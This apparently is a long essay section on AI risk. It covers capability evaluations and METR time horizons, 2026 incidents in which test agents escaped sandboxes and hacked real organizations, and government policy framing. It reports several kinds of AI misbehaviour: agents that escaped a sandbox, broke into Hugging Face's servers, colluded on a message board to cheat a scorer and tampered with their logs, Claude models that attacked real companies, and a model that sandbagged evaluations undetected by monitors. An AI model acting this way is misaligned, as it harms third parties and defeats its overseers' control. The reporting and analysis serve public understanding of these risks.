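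When a company stops a model from answering questions that could help someone make a poison, it also holds back useful research, so it matters whether the model would give an attacker much help. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by studying snake venom. Someone who wants to make a medicine may ask the same questions as someone who wants to make a poison.

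### How long a task can a model complete?

A different kind of evaluation measures general ability to carry out work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports each model's "time horizon", based on how long tasks take a skilled person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's staff first pay experts to do most of the tasks, which mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The staff then give an AI agent the same tasks, six times each, and fit a curve to its successes and failures. The curve slopes downward because models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer.

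If *t* is the time a task takes a person and *h* is the model's 50 percent horizon, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A task of length *h* gives a probability of one half. To get the 80 percent horizon, METR finds the shorter task length at which the curve reaches 0.8, which works out as *h* divided by 4^(1/β). If β is small, the curve is shallow and asking for more reliability reduces the horizon a great deal.

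For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, the horizon falls from about 12 hours to about 70 minutes. Huxiu attributed these numbers to Astra, but they appear to be METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, since *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of AI progress, also puts that model's 50 percent horizon at about 12 hours. The drop is roughly tenfold and implies a β of about 0.6. If the same curve held at the extremes, the 99 percent horizon would be about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result.

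In May 2026 METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its time-horizon estimates and warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* gives the model's 80 percent horizon as three hours and six minutes. If its 50 percent horizon was at least 16 hours, its horizon at the stricter 80 percent standard was less than a fifth as long.

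Which number matters depends on the risk. An accountant can't use a program that gets half of its tax returns wrong. But a criminal looking for a flaw in a bank's software can run a model a hundred times, ignore the failures and use the one attack that works, so even the 50 percent horizon may be too strict a measure. The gap between the two numbers is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon replace most workers, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could help a hacker.

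The gap is also weak evidence about whether progress is slowing. METR finds similar trends at both levels of reliability and estimates that horizons have doubled about every four months since 2023. At that pace, a tenfold gap is a delay of a little over a year.

A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, though people often take it to mean that the model can work alone for 12 hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks of that length. On tasks close to its horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human experts timed on the tasks also began without the background knowledge that an employee would have, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a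 new hire could do in two hours.

The longest tasks are the weakest part of the measurement. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the uncertainty range was 2.3 times the central estimate.

### Where evaluations can mislead

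Capability tests become less useful as models improve. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, so that test can't show whether the next model is better. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, an essay on METR's collection, argues that METR now needs tasks that take people from 16 hours to five days. Such tasks are expensive because experts have to be paid for days of work on each one. The lack of hard enough tests makes it especially difficult to show that a model is safe. If a model fails an easy test of a dangerous skill, its developer has a good reason not to worry, but once models pass all the easy tests, the developer has to build harder ones or rely on experts' opinions, as Anthropic mostly does for CB-2.

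A dangerous ability also doesn't lead to a predictable amount of harm. Shevlane and colleagues point out that risk depends on the world around a model, including how well society can cope. In cybersecurity, the same skill helps both attackers and defenders. OpenAI is reporting the two V8 flaws that Astra found, so V8's maintainers can fix them. Whether Astra makes software safer overall depends partly on whether defenders or attackers get to use it first, and testing the model alone can't measure that.

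The companies that sell the models also write the thresholds and run many of the tests. Anthropic, for example, chose an internal test of real engineering problems to help judge whether a model could replace its research staff, and it set 85 percent as the score it thinks such a model would reach. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8 percent.

Anthropic has also changed the wording of its CB-2 threshold, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The threshold used to describe a model that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert support, and now describes one that could functionally replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording seems harder to meet, because a model could greatly help a team of experts without replacing any of them. The company later said that Mythos 5 without safeguards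 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" and still judged it to be below CB-2.

Anthropic restricted what Mythos 5's public version, Fable 5, would do in biology. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* points out that companies make many decisions like this before a model has clearly crossed a threshold. It proposes intermediate warning levels based on whether a model removes particular obstacles to making a weapon. These would make the decisions easier to predict and criticize, although the company would still choose the levels. OpenAI's delay of Astra shows that a company will sometimes follow its own rules even when doing so sets it back. But outsiders can't force it to, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the US government's review of models before release is voluntary.

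Bostrom had warned that a machine might behave well only while that suited its goals. Shevlane and colleagues raised the same worry about evaluations, since a model that recognizes a test could behave differently in it. There is now some evidence that models have the skill to do this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the company's monitors catching it, even though they read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI had pushed Astra to evade the monitors, so this doesn't show that it would do so unprompted. But OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra is less likely to write down incriminating reasoning. A low score on a dangerous task is weaker evidence of safety if the model could have faked it undetected.

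### AGI in pieces

Evaluations broke the idea of AGI into parts more than they replaced it. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous abilities:

- attacking computer systems
- deceiving people
- persuading and manipulating people
- political strategy
- acquiring weapons
- planning over long periods
- developing AI
- knowing whether it is in a test
- spreading copies of itself

Bostrom's superintelligence would have nearly all of these capabilities. Researchers can test a model for each separately, and it may be excellent at one and poor at another.

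Capability evaluations let people act on a danger without settling what counts as AGI. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that OpenAI's president told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era," when the company released Astra. The safeguards didn't depend on whether he was right. A person who thinks the remark is absurd can still accept that Astra broke out of a browser and that strangers shouldn't have unrestricted access to the model.

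Some of the highest thresholds, however, are close to the old idea. One of Anthropic's covers AI that could replace large groups of leading scientists, or make them much faster, in areas where quick advances might be dangerous, and AI research is one of the areas it tests. A model that crossed this threshold in AI research would be helping to design its successors, as I. J. Good expected his ultraintelligent machine to do. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 hasn't crossed it, partly because the company has not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress. Looking for such a doubling is at least an attempt to detect the start of an intelligence explosion, which researchers in 2014 had no way to do.

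Testing abilities separately may miss what they do together. Shevlane and colleagues expected the most dangerous situations to involve several abilities at once. A model that can break into computers, plan for weeks and hide its reasoning might be much harder to stop than you would expect from its score on any one test. A forecast of human extinction based on those scores still needs arguments that the abilities would combine, that the model would use them against people, and that people would fail to stop it.

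## What did incidents with AI agents and misuse change?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Within two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real organizations' systems during tests, and Google's investigators described a criminal who used agents to steal login details. People who warned about AI could now point to events as well as arguments and test scores. They still disagreed with their critics about whether the models or the companies were to blame.

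An AI agent can cause harm itself, whereas a chatbot's dangerous advice causes harm only if a person acts on it. An incident involving an agent can therefore have a date, a victim and sometimes a police investigation, all of which journalists can report without explaining capability thresholds. Readers who distrust AI companies can also learn about it from other sources. Hugging Face, for example, announced the break-in on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible. In *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, Kahn and Forlini (2026) wrote that people had often dismissed earlier warnings as hypothetical or alarmist. Some security experts had told Kahn and Forlini that it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI", a reference to the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant, to make policymakers act.

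### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability, and had tried to keep them off the internet (OpenAI, 2026). The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in software meant to block their access, and inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

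Part of the test was probably impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examined about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason they gave was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Some tried to tamper with the records of their own actions, but they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

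This is strong evidence that AI agents can carry out a long attack on a defended company with nobody directing them. It doesn't show that they had any goal beyond a good score, or that customers' agents would do the same. OpenAI found that running the models with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold.

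OpenAI also decided what METR and Redwood could investigate. They examined the agents' behavior from 7 to 13 July, but not the company's safeguards or how well it had investigated the incident. Their investigation therefore supports OpenAI's account of what the agents did much better than its account of why nobody stopped them. Fortune (2026) reported criticism of these limits and of the six days the investigators had at OpenAI's offices.

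### Break-ins at other companies' tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own test records and found three incidents, then a fourth. In each, the instructions gave Claude a fictional target to break into and told it that it had no internet access. In fact, an error in a contractor's setup had left it connected. Anthropic describes the incidents in an assessment it published in September:

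- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library that programmers download from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into an outside organization's systems, then stopped when it recognized that they were real.
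- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abandon its task.

In July Anthropic described the incidents it then knew about as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. The company later decided it had trusted what the model wrote too much. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record and added hints that the systems were real. The model wrote more often that it might do real harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

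Anthropic calls this recklessness combined with biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that the company was real but assumed it had permission to attack. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it usually kept going when Anthropic repeated the run.

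Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases, and no goal beyond the assigned task. This is evidence against treating them as examples of the machine Bostrom described, which cooperates until it can safely turn on people. But Anthropic was assessing its own models and had studied the fourth incident only briefly. It had asked METR to investigate all four independently.

The public knows less about Meta's case. Gold, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes a spokesperson who said that Irregular, a testing company, had inadvertently given a model internet access. The model, Muse Spark, then exploited a security flaw at another company. NPR's Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's statement "very brief and vague". The statement establishes that a break-in happened but isn't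 enough to judge how the model behaved.

*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during security testing in May 2026. Irregular had given the fictional target the same name as a real company. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used publicly available login details in the other two. It stopped once it recognized that the companies were real. The methods were basic, so these cases are little evidence of Gemini's skill. They suggest that recognizing a real target can be enough to stop a model, although it did not stop Opus 4.7.

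Irregular confirmed to Sabin that the same security problems had led to incidents with other companies' models, so the cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google are not three independent security failures. The cases are better evidence about the models, because models from several companies attacked real organizations when a similar mistake allowed them to. However, we don't know how many other models had the same opportunity and didn't attack.

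A model can also take unauthorized actions when no one has made a mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which Mythos 5 did so after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

### Loss of control or poor engineering?

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks headlines about machines going rogue were misleading. In an interview published by the AI Now Institute, where she works, she said basic engineering would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. She also thinks OpenAI benefits from describing its models as having intentions, because this excuses the company and makes the models look powerful.

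OpenAI's own report supports much of her criticism. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a security alert led staff to agents using a message board during an ExploitGym test, and the staff on call said there was no need to stop it. On 5 July the company found that agents had taken control of the software that hosted the board. It made some repairs and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had built another message board. On 19 July, six days after the attack had ended, the company first noticed the activity that led it to discover the Hugging Face break-in.

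On the opposite reading, the incident was an early case of what people worried about loss of control had predicted. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* concedes that OpenAI had set a hacking test, removed safeguards and perhaps botched the test environment. It replies to the objection that the models were only doing what OpenAI had asked: "that's how misalignment was always going to work". A machine that destroyed the world to make paperclips would also be doing what somebody had asked. Many critics thought language models had made this story obsolete, because such models learn to imitate people and don't have goals. The essay answers that companies now also train models to complete tasks, which gives the models something like a goal of succeeding.

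OpenAI's findings from its training records fit this explanation. Cheating became more common during the training that contributed to the main model in the attack, and some of it earned rewards, which made the model more likely to cheat again. This is the reward hacking that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had illustrated with a cleaning robot ten years earlier.

The incident also resembles Bostrom's instrumental convergence, in that the agents gathered passwords, computers and internet access because these were useful for a narrow task. They were less like the machines Bostrom describes in how they treated their own survival. Greenblatt describes agents that recruited "sacrificial" agents to end their own runs so that the others could learn how the scorer worked. This isn't quite a counterexample, since an agent has less reason to keep running if others will pursue the same goal. But nobody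 has shown that these agents would have resisted being switched off.

Testing different models in the same faulty setup is one way to choose between the readings. Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident with a task that had no legitimate solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, none of the eight ordinary Claude models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 trained to be more willing to cheat attacked in 38 percent of runs. If poor security explained everything, the choice of model should have made little difference. OpenAI's hundredfold drop suggests that the surroundings matter too. However, both companies were testing their own models, and a model may behave differently in a simulation than on a real network.

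The readings also conflict less than they seem to, because a model's behavior is a product of engineering. Anthropic had some training exercises that rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible. It left them out of the final Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy and employees found the version without them more usable. The company now thinks leaving them out was a mistake. A critic can fairly call that poor engineering, but researchers who worry about loss of control have long said that developers don't know how to train models reliably. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* similarly argues that a company can be responsible for a model it doesn't fully control.

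The incident is better described as a temporary loss of control than a complete one, because people could still stop the models. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and OpenAI shut down the models within days of discovering what they had done. The loss of control lasted as long as it did largely because OpenAI had misjudged the earlier warnings.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) suggests treating the event as the kind of failure that any complicated technology produces. It compares the event to the Morris worm of 1988, a program that a graduate student wrote to measure the early internet. Because of a bug, the worm overwhelmed about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. Within weeks the United States announced its first computer emergency response team, although a wider network of such teams took until 2005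 to build. The essay calls for similar institutions for AI agents and warns against banning experiments.

This is sensible advice as long as the accidents stay small. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who coined the term "normal accidents", thought that societies might have to redesign or abandon some technologies because even good management couldn't make them safe. Learning from accidents also assumes that people survive them, which those who warn about extinction dispute.

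### How much can an incident prove?

An incident can prove that something is possible, but it is much harder to estimate from one incident how often the same thing will happen. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 records of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The three incidents it found involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate is far lower than the 80 percent in the simulation, but the two figures measure different things. Most of the 141,000 runs probably never combined an open connection, a task that Claude couldn't complete and a real organization that looked like the target. The simulation deliberately put Mythos 5 in a situation like that. Forecasting harm also requires knowing how often such situations will arise once companies use agents for ordinary work.

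A rise in the number of incidents in the news wouldn't show that models are behaving worse, because it could also mean that companies are searching their records and admitting what they find. Irregular says it had notified the relevant companies by late July, but Google confirmed its cases only in September, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported them.

The incidents are weaker evidence about how severe the harm could become. The models that attacked real organizations in these tests were pursuing small goals, and the known damage was limited. The argument that more capable models will do the same things on a larger scale is stronger than it was before July 2026, because the behavior has now been observed, but the larger scale is still a prediction. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, told Kahn and Forlini that the attack was "clear evidence" that society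 doesn't know how to make more powerful agents fully safe. That conclusion is reasonable, but it is much weaker than the claim that such agents will probably kill everyone.

### What criminals did with AI

When someone misuses AI, that person supplies the goal, so nobody has to settle what goals the model has. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker, probably seeking money, who broke into an organization's cloud computing account. The attacker then built a team of agents from a coding chatbot and a set of written instructions. The agents stole thousands of login credentials in under six hours and fixed technical problems without an operator. Investigators at Google's security company Mandiant traced the campaign, so the evidence doesn't depend on what the attacker or the chatbot's maker chose to say.

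The case is good evidence that agents can do much of the work of a large theft. It is weaker evidence of how much difference they made, because criminals have long used ordinary software to steal passwords in bulk, and the attacker had already broken in before assembling the agents. Measuring the difference would require knowing how long the same attacker would have taken without AI.

AI companies also publish their own cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. These are only the operations Anthropic caught, so they can't show how much misuse it missed.

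### Telling the story to voters

The Hugging Face incident made an impression on some people who had little sympathy for warnings about AI. *Hugging Face hack shows why we shouldn't trust AI*, in the conservative Washington Examiner, said that "AI doomers" who would use the incident to call for more oversight "have a point". Politicians also responded, especially in the autumn.

Engagious, an American firm that tests political messages, tried the story in focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial up or down as they listened to a script. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on two rounds of these dial tests, one on 28 and 29 July and the other on 13 and 20 August.

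In July, Engagious used a script that gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of what happened at Hugging Face. Both groups then found catastrophic risks plausible, and many people were horrified. Some brought up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but the resemblance to films no longer seemed to make the warning less believable. This fits the idea from the earlier message tests that warnings about extinction fail to move people because extinction is so far from anything they have experienced.

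The study can't show that the story caused the change. Focus groups are small, and Engagious doesn't give their size. It didn't randomly assign people to the two scripts, so the August groups may simply have been easier to persuade. They may also have picked up news about AI break-ins from the weeks in between. Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing, and it acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction. That acknowledgment alone might have disarmed skeptics, and it could explain why so many people mentioned films.

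Most participants had not heard of the Hugging Face incident before they arrived, even though the August groups met more than three weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. The incident had alarmed security experts, but many voters were apparently unaware of it, and it persuaded these participants only after someone explained it. A national poll that asked the same questions before and after July would therefore mainly measure how far the news had spread, and might find little change even if the story is very persuasive to people who hear it.

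The story may also have affected people's beliefs more than the policies they wanted. In the July round, participants already supported all six policies that Engagious described, including testing by the Department of Energy and mandatory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

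## How did governments redefine the problem?

A government that wants to make companies test their models or report incidents has to decide which models the rule covers. The term "AGI" doesn't help much, because nobody agrees on what it means. From 2023, officials wrote instead about "frontier AI", "systemic risk" and "catastrophic risk", and tied these terms to computing power, comparisons with other models, or numbers of deaths. In 2025, Britain and the United States took "safety" out of the names of their AI institutes and gave them a narrower focus on security. In September 2026, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Eight days later, he revived the grander vocabulary by announcing that his government would refer to AI as "super intelligence".

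### Frontier AI at Bletchley

Politicians talked about extinction and superintelligence in 2023. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, recall that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's extinction warning to the European Parliament that September. A month later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that in the most extreme and unlikely cases people might completely lose control of AI through "super intelligence". He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet.

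The declaration from Rishi Sunak's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 mentions neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence". Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed it along with the European Union. They agreed that particular risks arise at the "frontier" of AI, which they defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, as well as some narrow systems with comparably harmful abilities. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They described loss of control as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

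This wording let governments agree even if their forecasts differed. An official who expected superintelligence within ten years and one who thought it was a fantasy could both want somebody to test the newest models. But "frontier" describes a model's position relative to other models, and a model that falls behind is no less dangerous than before.

US Vice President Kamala Harris tried to widen the subject instead. In a speech in London on the summit's first day, she asked whether it wasn't "existential" for an older man to lose his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm. This stretched the word well beyond its usual meaning, but it put present harms on the agenda that week. Later hosts dropped "safety" from the title, calling the meetings the AI Action Summit (Paris, 2025) and the AI Impact Summit (New Delhi, 2026). In Paris, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about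 AI opportunity, not AI safety.

### What the laws measure

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, has extra rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable of these models and significantly affects the European market. The effect can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the products and services built on the models.

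A model belongs in this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Regulators presume this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add a model trained with fewer operations if it is equally capable or has an equivalent impact.

For a language model, engineers can estimate the number of operations with a simple formula:

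operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it is trained on. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the European threshold.

The same model falls below the threshold in California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. That law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It then defines catastrophic risk by the damage a model might do. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the developer's work on the model, or someone's use of it, must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. All of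 this must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The law excludes some cases, such as a model repeating information already public in a similar form. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, but they don't need permission to release a model.

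Trump's executive order of June 2026 uses another measure, a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) requires agencies to develop classified tests of this ability and choose a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then determines whether a model has crossed it.

| Rule | Category | What puts a model in it |
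|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose model with systemic risk | Capabilities that match or exceed the most advanced models, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations, or a Commission decision that the model is equivalent |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ training operations |
| US order of June 2026 | Covered frontier model | Cyber ability above a threshold based on classified tests |

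Officials can apply these rules without deciding whether a system is AGI. Most definitions of AGI are based on comparing a machine with people, whereas the European test is based on comparison with other machines, the Californian test on a number of operations, and the American test on a single skill. The European and Californian rules still require generality. A general-purpose model under the AI Act must competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and a foundation model under SB 53 must be designed for generality of output. A model that Morris and colleagues would have called Emerging AGI could meet either description.

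Each test has a weakness. Training operations are easy to count but are a poor guide to danger, since a well-designed model can do more with less computing power. The June 2026 order measures a dangerous ability directly, but it wouldn't cover a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses and bad at hacking. SB 53 counts only single incidents, so the harm wouldn't qualify if a hiring program wrongly rejected a million people one at a time.

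SB 53 also sets a low bar for "catastrophic". Shevlane and colleagues had written about tens of thousands of deaths, while the California law requires only 51. This makes the law useful against risks far smaller than extinction, but it also means that a politician who supports action on "catastrophic risk" may not be worried about humanity's survival.

SB 53 differed from SB 1047, the bill on large models that Newsom had vetoed a year earlier, more in what it required of developers than in how it described the risk. Bareis and colleagues call SB 1047 alarmist and quote a description of its purpose as preventing harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", but both bills used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Under SB 1047, developers would have had to be able to shut their models down, and could have faced legal liability for failing to take reasonable care. SB 53 mostly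 requires them to publish and report. A company could have opposed the first bill and accepted the second because of these requirements alone, so SB 53's more sober description of the risk may not be why it passed.

### From safety to security

When Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the government said the institute would examine everything from bias and misinformation to the unlikely possibility of humanity losing control of AI. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

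Kyle also said that the institute's work wouldn't change, which was mostly true of its research on advanced models. The institute kept testing them and studying loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended. The "security" framing therefore still covered some distant and some present dangers, and the harms it left out were mainly those from ordinary, lawful use of AI.

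Critics objected to this change. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, was concerned that the government had dropped bias from the work of its AI institute and would leave a range of harms to people and society unaddressed. For example, a security agency wouldn't normally look for a landlord whose software rejects tenants because of their race. The best defense of the change is that a small technical institute can't do everything, and Britain already has regulators for equality and data protection. But those regulators don't have the AI institute's early access to new models, so they may find it harder to trace the source of a biased decision.

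The American institute changed more. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center kept its voluntary agreements with companies and its role in testing models. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He also gave it the new tasks of assessing foreign AI systems and opposing burdensome regulation of American technology by other governments.

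Calling risks "demonstrable" answers the old complaint that AI risk was speculative, at least in the sense of lacking direct evidence. But discrimination by software is also demonstrable, and researchers had documented it for years before anyone tested a chatbot on virology. The administration's priorities explain discrimination's absence from the list better than a lack of evidence does.

The government was still concerned about bias. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump signed an order in July 2025 to stop federal agencies from using models with "ideological biases or social agendas". In the order, "bias" meant political views the administration objected to, whereas AI ethics researchers had mostly used the word to mean that a system treated some groups of people unfairly.

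By June 2026, security also meant getting AI into the armed forces. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* describes a presidential memorandum directing the military and intelligence agencies to speed up their use of advanced models. The memorandum also barred companies from disabling or modifying, without government approval, a system that American forces depend on. This rule also reflects a worry about control, but the worry is that a supplier will take the system away. Someone who feared that the system itself would escape control might want the company to remain able to disable it.

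### Trump's "super intelligence"

On 14 September 2026, Trump wrote on social media that the idea of AI taking over the world and wiping out humanity was "a HOAX". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he was responding to the heads of several AI companies, who had called for more government oversight. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had just argued for slower development, partly because of the attack on Hugging Face. Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centers.

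Eight days later, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", and that all American government documents would now call it "super intelligence". He had already asked his social media followers to vote on new names, and "superior intelligence" had won at least one of the polls. Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, points out that the word already had a meaning, and that it wasn't clear whether Trump intended to refer to it. If federal agencies followed his instruction literally, they would use the term even for spam filters, and an official who wanted to warn about machines far more capable than people would need another word.

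In the same speech, Trump promised to encourage super intelligence, "not rein it in", and rejected international control of it as a "globalist scheme". Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, quotes his reason, that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins." Trump thus claimed both that AI is enormously powerful and that warnings about it are absurd, two claims that usually come from opposite sides.

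These claims are compatible if AI will reliably do what its owners want. Bostrom was alarmed that a leading project might gain a decisive advantage because its machine might have the wrong goals. Someone who takes the advantage seriously but not the problem with goals has a strong reason to build superintelligence first, which could lead to the kind of arms race Gubrud described in 1997. So people who warn about superintelligence can't assume that a government will become cautious once they persuade it that the technology is powerful.

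Sinha objects to the language of both sides. He thinks that words such as "intelligence" and "rogue" encourage people to see minds in software that predicts text, and that this derails regulation. He's right that regulators can't learn what a system can do from its new name. But they don't learn much from calling it a text predictor either, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were also built on models that predict text.

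In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the federal personnel office among its members. The force's stated purpose was to keep America ahead in super intelligence while protecting the interests of all Americans. The week before, Trump had said that AI companies had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves.

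Trump's tone softened in November, but his position changed less than it seemed to. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) quotes him in an interview as saying, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Duster (2026), in *Trump warns against slowing down AI*, had already reported that he was not against some guardrails on 13 September, the day before he called the danger a hoax.

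On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. News organizations disagree about what he said next. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House press pool reports, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) gives the phrase as "any form of globalist regulation". Opposing a global regulator would still leave room for a strict American law, whereas opposing all robust regulation would rule out both. He announced no new rule. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that China's president, Xi Jinping, called at the same talks for AI to remain under human control.

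### Did superintelligence lead policy astray?

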